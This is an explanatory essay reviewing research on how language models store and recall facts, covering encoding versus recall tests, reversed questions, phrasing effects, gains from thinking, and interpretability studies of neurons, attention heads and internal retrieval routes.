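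Another problem is that the passage may help the model guess. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the objects under instructions to avoid obvious ones, and further checks rejected nearly two-thirds of its candidates. But the instructions give "tennis player" as an excellent object after "is a British professional", and a model with no information about the person could guess that from a short list of sports.

Guessing probably doesn't explain most of the results. Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, and some of those must reflect real knowledge, so guessing accounts for less than 14%. The strongest models still encoded nearly everything when Calderon and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, which requires every graded answer to be right. However, a larger model makes better guesses, and it may pass the stricter threshold by repeating the same correct guess eight times. A more direct test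 would use passages about events after the model's training ended. The model cannot have stored those facts, so its success rate would show how often it can guess the answer from the passage.

Calderon and colleagues checked several other possible sources of error. A grader based on GPT-5 agreed with theirs on 98.2% of 4,160 answers, and different ways of treating partly right answers hardly changed the profiles. They also reviewed 237 facts on which four strong models all failed at least one question, and removed 43 bad ones. They found three errors in another sample of 50 facts on which three of the four models had failed. Such errors matter more here than in an ordinary test, because one faulty question is enough to make a known fact count as a recall failure.

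### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues compared popular facts, from the most visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages, with rare facts, from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that rare facts are usually stored but hard to recall, and that earlier researchers blamed limited memory too readily.

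Most of this model's failures on rare facts are failures of recall. Out of 100 rare facts, about 5 are not encoded and about 35 are encoded but not recalled. This doesn't show that rarity affects recall more than storage, because encoding rates are so close to 100% that they leave little room for a difference in percentage points. Rare facts fail the encoding test 11 times as often as popular ones (5.5% against 0.5%), but fail at recall only 2.4 times as often (36.7% against 15.4%).

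A yes-or-no measure of encoding also hides how well the model learned each fact. If a fact appeared only a few times in training, the model may have learned it so weakly that it can produce the fact only when the prompt includes a hundred words of the original passage. This can be called a recall failure, but more training on the fact might fix it just as well as better recall methods.

### Reversed questions

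Earlier research found that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot say what B is, a failure called the reversal curse. Results on WikiProfile show a milder version of this failure. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts in the direct order and 74% in reverse, and 12 of the 13 models did worse in reverse. The pattern remained when Calderon and colleagues included facts that were not encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places. These checks address the objection that the encoding tests favour direct questions because both have the same answer.

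Success in one direction also only weakly predicts success in the other. If the two were independent, GPT-5 would recall about 61% of its encoded facts in both directions (0.829 × 0.74), and it actually recalls about 65%.

The disadvantage on reverse questions disappeared when the questions were multiple-choice. Nine models did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well in both directions. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have stored the link in both directions but fail to recall it in reverse.

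Multiple choice is a weaker test, however, because the model only has to recognise the answer or rule out the others. For example, one option for Paterson's band is Friends Again, which the question rules out. Reverse questions also sometimes need extra details to make the answer unique. A question asking which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival has to name the director, and the director's name may be enough to identify the film among four options.

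### Recognising an answer is easier than stating it

A model that recognises an answer may have learned the fact only partially. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested this by inventing 150 facts that no model could have seen before, such as a cure for a fictional disease. They trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact. Throughout training, they tested whether the models could state the answer and whether they could correctly judge a proposed one.

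All eight models learned to judge answers before they could state them. For a time, a model could judge answers well while stating almost none of them. A test during that period would have found facts that the model recognised but could not state. Further training on the same facts usually narrowed this gap.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash using stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For the least documented events, the models could neither state nor recognise the answer. With somewhat more coverage they could recognise it but not state it, and with the most coverage they could do both. This fits the weak-learning explanation of rare facts, although nobody outside the companies that trained the models knows how often each fact appeared in the training data.

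Another experiment by Davidson and colleagues supports the recall explanation. After the models had learned the invented facts, the researchers trained them on unrelated ones. The models' ability to state the original answers collapsed, but their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. Since the models had once been able to state the facts and still retained something of them, the facts had probably become harder to recall.

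A model can also accept an answer that it would not give itself. When Davidson and colleagues continued training models on a changed version of a fact, the models stated only the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. On a test that offers one answer at a time, such a model would appear to hold contradictory beliefs.

Question format matters more widely than this. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published intermediate versions. They tested each fact in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false judgments, with ten paraphrases per format.

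They reasoned that if the model kept one copy of each fact for all purposes, a fact it could retrieve in one format should also be available in any other format it had mastered. In 47.9% of 1,031 cases, the model did not produce the fact in the other format by the expected time. The figure for a 32-billion-parameter model was 50.3%.

These figures probably overstate the evidence against a single copy of each fact. Elhelo and colleagues counted a format as mastered once the model could reliably retrieve a quarter of the facts in it, so the model could still fail on the rest because it was not yet good at the format. A statistical analysis without this threshold gives firmer evidence. In the final 7B model, 23% of the variation in scores came from particular combinations of fact and format, beyond the general difficulty of either.

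Elhelo and colleagues also found that facts which first appeared in a format where the model produces the answer generally appeared in the other formats too, but the reverse did not generally hold. Together with the results on invented facts, this makes success at multiple choice poor evidence that the model could state the answer if asked in the right way. WikiProfile's completion test is better evidence because the model has to produce the answer itself, but it still measures success in only one format and gives the model a great deal of help.

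### Why did phrasing seem to make no difference?

Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 comparisons between a wording close to Wikipedia's and a conversational one. They conclude that phrasing is "not a factor" in their results, but other studies, including *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, find that many individual answers change with the phrasing.

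The results don't conflict, because Calderon and colleagues compared overall success rates, in which opposite changes cancel out. Suppose a model gives these results on the 2,150 facts:

| | Right in conversational wording | Wrong in conversational wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in Wikipedia-like wording** | 1,400 | 150 |
| **Wrong in Wikipedia-like wording** | 150 | 450 |

The model gets 1,550 facts (72.1%) right under each wording, but 300 facts (14%) are right under only one of the two. That leaves 65.1% right under both, which is what WikiProfile requires. In this example, phrasing makes another 7% of the facts look like recall failures, compared with a test that uses a single wording.

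The comparisons could also have missed small differences in the totals. Running 104 tests produces some significant results by chance, so Calderon and colleagues applied a strict correction, under which a single real effect among the 104 would need a p-value below about 0.0001. For two independent samples of 2,150 facts with success rates near 72%, that requires a difference of about five percentage points. In the tests by Faghih and colleagues, average accuracy typically changed by no more than that.

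WikiProfile also uses only two phrasings per direction, and the conversational one is a light rewrite of the other, so a fact that passes both could still fail under a third. But its majority rule over eight samples removes some random changes between phrasings, so it should show fewer changes than a test that samples one answer per phrasing.

An evaluator could use the existing data to determine how much phrasing matters in WikiProfile by comparing the number of facts that pass under only one phrasing with the number whose results change between two batches of answers to the same phrasing.

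### What does thinking recover?

Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and its recall of popular facts by 11.3. For GPT-5, thinking reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most about 20% of those that were not encoded. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that thinking mainly helps models retrieve stored facts. The comparison is less reliable for the strongest models, since Gemini 3 Pro had only about 40 unencoded facts, of which thinking recovered about six. GPT-5-mini allows a better comparison because it had about 360 unencoded facts. Thinking recovered 19% of them, compared with 52% of the encoded ones.

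The difference could also arise because some answers are easier to infer than others. A fact that a model cannot produce even when given the passage is likely to be harder in every way, including harder to infer. And if the passage helped the model guess some of the "encoded" answers, thinking might produce similar clues and lead to the same guesses. Calderon and colleagues reply that their questions ask for single facts and need no chain of deductions. That makes inference less likely but still possible. In their own example, a model that knows Oasis came from Manchester could guess that the band first played at the Boardwalk, a well-known Manchester club.

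Thinking could also help by making answers more varied, so that at least one is more often right. In most of the models trained to think, however, it also increased the number of questions they answered correctly nearly every time, which greater variety alone cannot do. The three larger Gemma models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, more often gave at least one right answer but less often gave right answers consistently. Their gain looks more like the result of extra guesses than of better recall.

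In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) examined how thinking produces these gains. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, all of which can answer with thinking on or off. They took 1,000 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, the latter covering the same four relations as in *Inside-Out*.

The researchers sampled 100 answers per question and measured the chance that at least one of k answers was right. Thinking raised this chance for every model on both sets of questions, often by more at higher k. For Qwen on SimpleQA, the chance nearly doubled. The researchers see this as a sign that thinking brings out facts that are otherwise practically unreachable. Lucky guesses can also raise a score that needs only one right answer in 100, but single-answer accuracy rose too, and answers for the four relations are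 hard to guess.

Splitting a complicated question into steps doesn't seem to be the main reason. About 90% of the SimpleQA questions ask for a single fact. The others did not clearly benefit more, though there were too few of them to rule out a moderate difference.

Gekhman and colleagues propose two mechanisms instead. One is that a model does some computation for every token it writes, so a longer text gives it more computation before it answers, regardless of the text's content. To test this, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The table compares the accuracy of single answers. The last three rows leave out 25 SimpleQA and 39 EntityQuestions questions.

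| Before the answer | SimpleQA | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Own thinking, if it states facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Own thinking, if all its stated facts are correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Repeating a meaningless sentence produced about four-fifths of the gain in single-answer accuracy. Some of this may come from switching the model into its thinking mode, in which it may have had more training. Writing the sentence only once also switches the mode on, but accuracy was lower than with repetition, so the length itself helped. On SimpleQA, the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

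The other proposed mechanism is factual priming, in which stating related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's thinking and removed those that repeated the question or gave away the answer. They then turned thinking off and gave the model the remaining facts with the question. This helped much more than meaningless text of the same length. A stricter filter that removed every fact mentioning the answer reduced the benefit but didn't eliminate it.

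In an example from Gekhman and colleagues, a model could not name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, but it answered correctly when given a list of the other nine. They present this as priming, but the list also rules out nine wrong answers. When the model was given meaningless text instead, it named the seventh king, a mistake the list would have prevented. Facts in a model's thinking can therefore help by narrowing the possible answers as well as by aiding retrieval.

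Thinking can also introduce errors. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of final answers were right when all the facts in the thinking were correct, compared with 32.2% when at least one was wrong. Part of that difference arises because harder questions produce more errors of both kinds, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared several attempts at the same question. Even that difference doesn't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, since both may result from a poor start. The gains in the table's last row depend on checking each fact with a web search, so a model working alone could not achieve them in the same way.

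Elhelo and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning may also help by letting the model approach a fact as if the question had come in a different format. They identified small sets of a model's parameters that mattered for one fact in one question format. When they disabled the set for the format in use, reasoning recovered much of the lost performance. When they disabled the sets for other formats, performance fell more with reasoning than with direct answering.

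No independent team appears to have repeated the WikiProfile experiment. *Thinking to Recall* gives related evidence, but the two studies share two researchers and both test Gemini 2.5 models. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) supports the general conclusion with four reasoning models and two other sets of trivia-style questions. Telling the models to think step by step improved their recall, although they do not need this instruction for mathematics or programming. Reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers during training, also improved recall. Testing a model only with its default thinking may therefore still underestimate what it has stored.

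Additional reasoning does not help every model. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions for which reliable sources give more than one answer. The strongest models usually gave a documented answer but often left out others, and the best model with more than a trillion parameters gave a complete set for only 52% of the questions. Additional reasoning substantially improved completeness for some of the strongest models, but it sometimes made smaller models drop the less prominent answer.

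## Do different wordings reach a fact by different internal routes?

A model may give the right answer under only some wordings because the other wordings fail to start the computation that retrieves the fact. Faghih and colleagues suggest this for the models they tested, writing that equivalent questions may activate different attention patterns and trigger "different retrieval paths". They see the difference between any-wording and all-wordings accuracy as consistent with this idea. But they looked only at the models' answers, which at least two other accounts also explain.

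On the guessing account, the model never stored the fact and its right answers are luck. On the weak-storage account, the model has stored the fact so faintly that the right answer is almost level with a rival, and any small change can put either one ahead. On the separate-routes account, the model has stored the fact well, but only some wordings start a retrieval route, the internal computation that leads to it. The accounts predict different things:

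| | Guessing | Weak storage | Separate routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of the right answer | No better than for an invented subject | Close to zero under most wordings | Large under some wordings, clearly negative under others |
| Repeated samples of one wording | Right at about the guess rate | Switch between the right answer and a rival | Nearly always right or nearly always wrong |
| Wrong answers | Many different ones, or one common object for many subjects | Mostly one or two close rivals | Whatever the failing wording favours, often for many subjects |
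| Hidden states | Nothing specific to the fact | A faint signal for the right answer | A strong signal that some wordings fail to use |
| Further training | Only text that states the fact helps | More exposure to the fact helps under all wordings | Practice with the failing wording on other facts helps |

Scoring answers to a set of paraphrases as right or wrong provides none of these measurements. Different explanations may also hold for different facts in the same model.

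### How a small margin changes the answer

Suppose that each rewording shifts the right answer's margin by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log-probability scale. If the average margin is μ, the standard deviation is σ and the shifts follow a normal distribution, the share of wordings with a right answer is:

P(right) = Φ(μ/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model gets a fact with an average margin of 3 right under practically every wording, and a fact with an average margin of 0.2 right under about 66% of them. It runs the same computation for both facts, and its answer for the second changes between wordings only because the margin is small.

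Repeated sampling can reveal such near-ties. If two answers share all the probability and the margin is 0.2, the model samples the right one 55% of the time. A fact with separate routes might have a margin of +3 under one wording and −3 under another, so the model would sample the right answer 95% of the time under the first and 5% under the second.

In BERT's answers about DirectX, Microsoft's margin over Intel was −1.15 with "developed by", +0.07 with "created by" and at least +1.42 with "released". Microsoft, the right answer, barely won with "created by", but the difference between the margins for "developed by" and "released" is too large to dismiss as a near-tie.

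The TruthfulQA results for Qwen-3 8B also suggest that near-ties are not the whole explanation. The model's answers changed much more often between wordings than between repeated samples of one wording. Near-ties alone would have made the two rates almost equal. Some rewordings must therefore shift the probabilities considerably, but the same computation can still produce a large shift when its input changes.

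No published study appears to have tested whether small margins predict which answers will change. An evaluator could test this without looking at hidden states if the model's output probabilities are available.

### How a transformer recalls a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention carries information from one position in the text to another, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the hidden state at each position separately. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how these parts produce an answer in GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. They used about 1,200 queries per model, all of which the model answered correctly. For "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple", the process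 has three steps:

1. **Enriching the subject.** The MLPs in the early layers add information about Beats Music to the hidden state at the last token of its name.
2. **Passing on the relation.** Attention carries information from "is owned by" to the last position in the text, where the model will produce its answer.
3. **Extracting the object.** In later layers, attention uses the relation to pick out the answer from the subject's hidden state and carries it to the last position.

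To study the enrichment, Geva and colleagues translated the subject's hidden state into its 50 highest-scoring words. In the upper layers, close to half of these words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Cancelling the output of ten successive early MLPs in GPT-2 lowered this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention output lowered it by less than 30%.

For the other two steps, they stopped the last position from receiving information from certain words. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%, and blocking the subject in later layers lowered it by up to 60%. In 68.2% of GPT-2's queries, the output of at least one attention layer already had the final answer as its top word. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so the last step has to select it from much other information.

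The blocking and cancelling experiments provide causal evidence because they change one part of the computation and measure the effect. Translating a hidden state into words only approximates its contents. Geva and colleagues left out queries that the models got wrong, so they could not see which step fails when a wording leads to a wrong answer.

GPT models process text from left to right, so nothing after the subject can affect the subject's hidden state. "Beats Music is owned by" and "Beats Music belongs to" therefore produce exactly the same enriched subject. If a model answers only one of them correctly, the difference must arise when it passes on the relation or extracts the object. In "Who owns Beats Music?", the relation comes before the subject, so it can also affect the enrichment.

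### Several weak signals that add up

The model adds up several partial signals, so the wording may not determine which route is used. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied 106 prompts on ten relations, mainly with the open model Pythia-2.8b. The scores that determine a transformer's output depend almost linearly on the sum of the outputs of all its parts, so one can calculate how much each part directly adds to the score of each possible answer.

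Researchers found that when a model completes "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads (the separate units in an attention layer) respond mainly to the subject and raise the scores of things connected with it, such as Italy and Rome. Other heads respond mainly to "country" and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject. Mixed heads do both, and the MLPs at the last position also raise the scores of many countries. Italy scores highest because both the subject and the relation raise its score.

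These signals can also support answers to a different question from the one in the prompt. One head favours "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". When prompted for the Colosseum's country, Pythia ranked Italy first, followed by Albania, which is incorrect, and Rome, which is the city where the Colosseum stands.

With invented scores, the following example shows how a rewording that weakens the relation signal could change the answer:

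| Answer | Subject signal | Relation signal, clear wording | Total | Relation signal, less clear wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 3.0 | 2.0 | **5.0** | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| Rome | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 | **3.5** |
| Albania | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model has stored a strong link between the Colosseum and Italy, and the same attention heads contribute under both wordings. The answer changes to Rome only because the less clear wording gives a weaker boost to country names. This case falls between weak storage and separate routes, and I doubt we can draw a sharp line between the two in a model that adds up contributions from its parts.

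If recall works this way, an answer like "Rome" suggests that the relation signal was too weak, and an answer like "Albania" suggests that the subject signal was. Chughtai and colleagues did not test this, and they leave paraphrases to future work. Their calculation measures each part's direct contribution to the score, not the effect of removing that part. However, they also replaced the output of the main relation heads with output from other prompts, and this did not reduce performance on average. That is causal evidence that those heads do not depend on the subject.

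Chughtai and colleagues also offer a partial explanation for the reversal curse, though they call their evidence indirect. A head that makes "Italy" a more likely answer when the input is "Colosseum" does not help the model get from "Italy" to "Colosseum". Reversed questions are probably the clearest case in which a question needs a different route, although they are not paraphrases.

### Do the same neurons respond to every wording?

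Some researchers have looked for the place where a model stores a fact. According to the knowledge-neuron theory, a fact sits in a small number of neurons, the individual units inside the MLPs. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) describes the usual way to find them. The researcher raises a neuron's activation from a baseline w′ to its actual value w̄ in small steps and adds up the effect on F, the probability of the right answer:

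Attr(w) = (w̄ − w′) ∫₀¹ [∂F(w′ + α(w̄ − w′)) / ∂w] dα

Neurons whose score exceeds a threshold count as knowledge neurons. Researchers often compute these scores from only one wording of each fact. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) warns that this may give inaccurate results, because models' performance varies so much between queries.

If the neurons belong to the fact, all its wordings should lead to the same ones. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this with ParaRel's wordings on GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b. For each fact, they computed the following overlap score:

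CS = (neurons found for more than one wording) / (neurons found for any wording)

A fact counted as "inconsistent" if its score fell below a threshold. With a fixed threshold, three methods of finding neurons all classed the same 42% of facts as inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2 and 77% in LLaMA3. An automatic threshold gave 53%, 70% and 70%. The automatic threshold is set where it best divides the scores into two groups, so it would class some facts as inconsistent in almost any data.

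Chen and colleagues conclude that for most facts, the neurons depend on the query rather than the fact. The overlap score makes this look more certain than it is, because every wording can add new neurons to its denominator. Suppose a fact has nine wordings with ten neurons each, of which two are shared by all nine wordings and the other eight are unique to each. The score is then 2/74, or about 0.03, which matches the average for inconsistent facts in LLaMA3. A fact with such a low score may still have some neurons that every wording uses. Even the "consistent" facts in LLaMA3 averaged only 0.16 to 0.19.

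The overlap score is correlational, but Chen and colleagues also erased neurons by setting their weights to zero. The table gives their results for LLaMA3. In the three middle columns, a higher score means the edit was better at removing the fact while leaving unrelated answers unchanged. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a large increase means the edit damaged the model's general ability.

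| Neurons erased | Original wording | Other wordings | Unrelated questions | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent facts, one wording's neurons | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent facts, one wording's neurons | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent facts, all wordings' neurons | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Inconsistent facts, neurons active across wordings | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

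For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons found for one wording had almost no effect on the model's answers to the other wordings, which is causal evidence that the model can answer those wordings without these neurons. But some of the neurons may simply respond to the words of the template, so the result does not show that they hold a separate copy of the fact. Chen and colleagues used random neurons as a control. A stricter control would use the neurons found for a different subject in the same template.

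The last row of the table weakens their conclusion. For that test, they chose neurons whose activation scores were high and varied little between wordings. Erasing these had three-quarters as much effect on other wordings as erasing all the neurons (0.30 against 0.40), and did far less damage. So even inconsistent facts seem to depend partly on neurons shared by several wordings.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues suppressed the strongest attention connections for a query. This lowered the activation of that query's knowledge neurons and the probability of the answer, but hardly changed the activation of the neurons for other wordings. They infer that attention selects which neurons to use. Suppressing the connections did cause the drop in the answer's probability, but a model with only one route would also do worse if it received less information about the subject.

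A model could also reach the same right answer through partly different neurons for each wording, and the overlap score doesn't measure whether the answer changed. *One Mind, Many Tongues* mentions earlier work in which separate groups of neurons could each express the same fact independently.

Overlap figures need a baseline, as studies of other tasks show. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traces circuits, the connections inside a model that matter most for a task, in models that rate text. On one task, the 200 most important connections before and after rewording the instruction had an overlap of 74.9%. With the wording unchanged, two halves of the same data gave an overlap of only 65% to 70%. The rewording therefore changed the circuit no more than a new sample of data did. Renaming labels in the prompt, such as those that mark its fields,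 lowered the overlap by a further 10 to 25 points.

*Query Circuits* (2025) traced circuits for several wordings of one randomly chosen query, in a task where the model has to work out which of two people receives something. The circuits, each with 500 connections, overlapped only in part. All of them shared 66 connections, and another 23 appeared in every circuit except the one for the original wording.

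### Telling recall from guessing inside the model

A model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it knows about the author or because her name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, asked whether the two look different inside a model. They built sets of examples for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, with four classes:

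- **Exact recall.** The model gives the right answer to a question about a well-known subject, the answer is stable across paraphrases, and filters find no cue in the name or template that would give it away.
- **Heuristics.** The model gives a stable answer about an invented person, so it must be relying on such a cue.
- **Guesswork.** The answer is of the right type but not stable across paraphrases.
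- **Ordinary text.** The model continues a sentence with something other than a fact.

Saynova and colleagues used causal tracing, which damages the information about the subject and then restores the hidden state at one position and layer at a time. A state matters if restoring it brings back the answer's probability. For exact recall, the middle MLPs at the last token of the subject mattered most, which fits the idea that these layers hold facts. For guesswork, the late layers at the last position in the text mattered most. For heuristics, no single position was decisive.

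They also repeated the blocking experiment of Geva and colleagues. In GPT-2 XL, stopping the last position from using the subject lowered the prediction's probability by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for ordinary text. A small classifier given only the causal-tracing results classified 72% to 78% of examples correctly, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance.

These are causal results about what each class of prediction depends on, but they can't show that unstable answers are guesses, because Saynova and colleagues used stability to define the classes. They called a prediction confident if it was among the model's top three under at least five paraphrases, and unconfident if it appeared under only one. If a model had stored a fact well but could reach it through only one wording, the fact would count as guesswork. The guesswork class also includes wrong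 answers, which may account for some of the internal differences between the classes.

Saynova and colleagues point out that, within each class, the results changed with the probability of the prediction, so the contrast between recall and guesswork may also partly reflect the difference between large and small margins. A more direct test would be to train the classifier on clear cases of recall and guessing, matched for probability, and then apply it to right answers that appear under only some wordings.

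The study also gives reason for caution about earlier accounts of recall, such as that of Geva and colleagues, who took their queries from CounterFact. Saynova and colleagues examined the 1,209 CounterFact queries that GPT-2 XL answers correctly and found 510 where the model probably relied on heuristics and 365 about subjects too obscure for it to have memorised the fact. When they mixed their three classes of factual prediction in equal parts, the average looked like exact recall, although two-thirds of the examples were something else.

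### Changing the route without changing the fact

The best causal evidence for separate routes is that further training on list-style requests about other facts let a model retrieve most of the 300 facts it had learned only as plain statements, as the separate-routes account predicts. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* also reports the effects of intervening in the model's hidden states.

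One experiment used facts that the model got right when completing a statement ending in "is" but wrong when given a list-style request. Copying the hidden state from the end of the statement into the same position in the request restored nearly all the right answers. Copying the state at the country's name or inserting a random state of the same size restored none.

The copied state did not need to contain the fact. States copied from a statement about a different country and from "The weather today is" worked almost as well, and the latter restored at least 98.9% of the answers at every layer tested. In a second version of the experiment, with all 300 facts and eight training runs, the success rate was 0.001 without copying and reached 0.942 with a state from a different fact.

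Since "The weather today is" contains nothing about the country or the fact, the model must have been able to get both from the list-style request. The request lacked only something at its end to start the retrieval. In the earliest layers, the copied state may do little more than replace the last token with "is". That would make the result easier to explain without weakening it, because it would show how small a change can start the retrieval. But the model was trained on the facts in only one form, so the experiment shows that separate routes can exist without measuring how often they explain failures in ordinary models.

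*User as Engram* (2026) describes a smaller case in which researchers wrote four facts into a model, each tied to a trigger phrase, and tested five other phrasings of each fact. The right answer came first for half of the phrasings, ranging from four out of five for a fact about a doctor to one out of five for a favourite spice. Phrasings that ended in the same words as the trigger usually worked. All five phrasings worked when the researchers wrote each fact into the model under every one of them, but the phrasings were then no longer new to the model.

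Training a model to be consistent doesn't necessarily improve recall. Elazar and colleagues trained a version of BERT only for consistency, and it was usually wrong. A model can meet such an objective by giving the same answer to every prompt.

### Testing ordinary models

Researchers could adapt the copying experiment to facts that an ordinary model answers correctly under only some wordings. They would choose one wording that reliably works and one that reliably fails, using repeated samples to exclude near-ties. They would then copy the model's internal state at the end of the working prompt into the failing one.

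The copied state should come from a different fact, because a late hidden state from the same fact may already contain the answer. If copying restores the right answer by a large margin, the fact was probably available to the model under the failing prompt, but that wording did not trigger its retrieval. A small margin would suggest that the fact is weakly stored. The researcher should also repeat the procedure with invented subjects of the same kind. If the copied state makes the model give the same answer for them, the wording that worked was only producing a guess.
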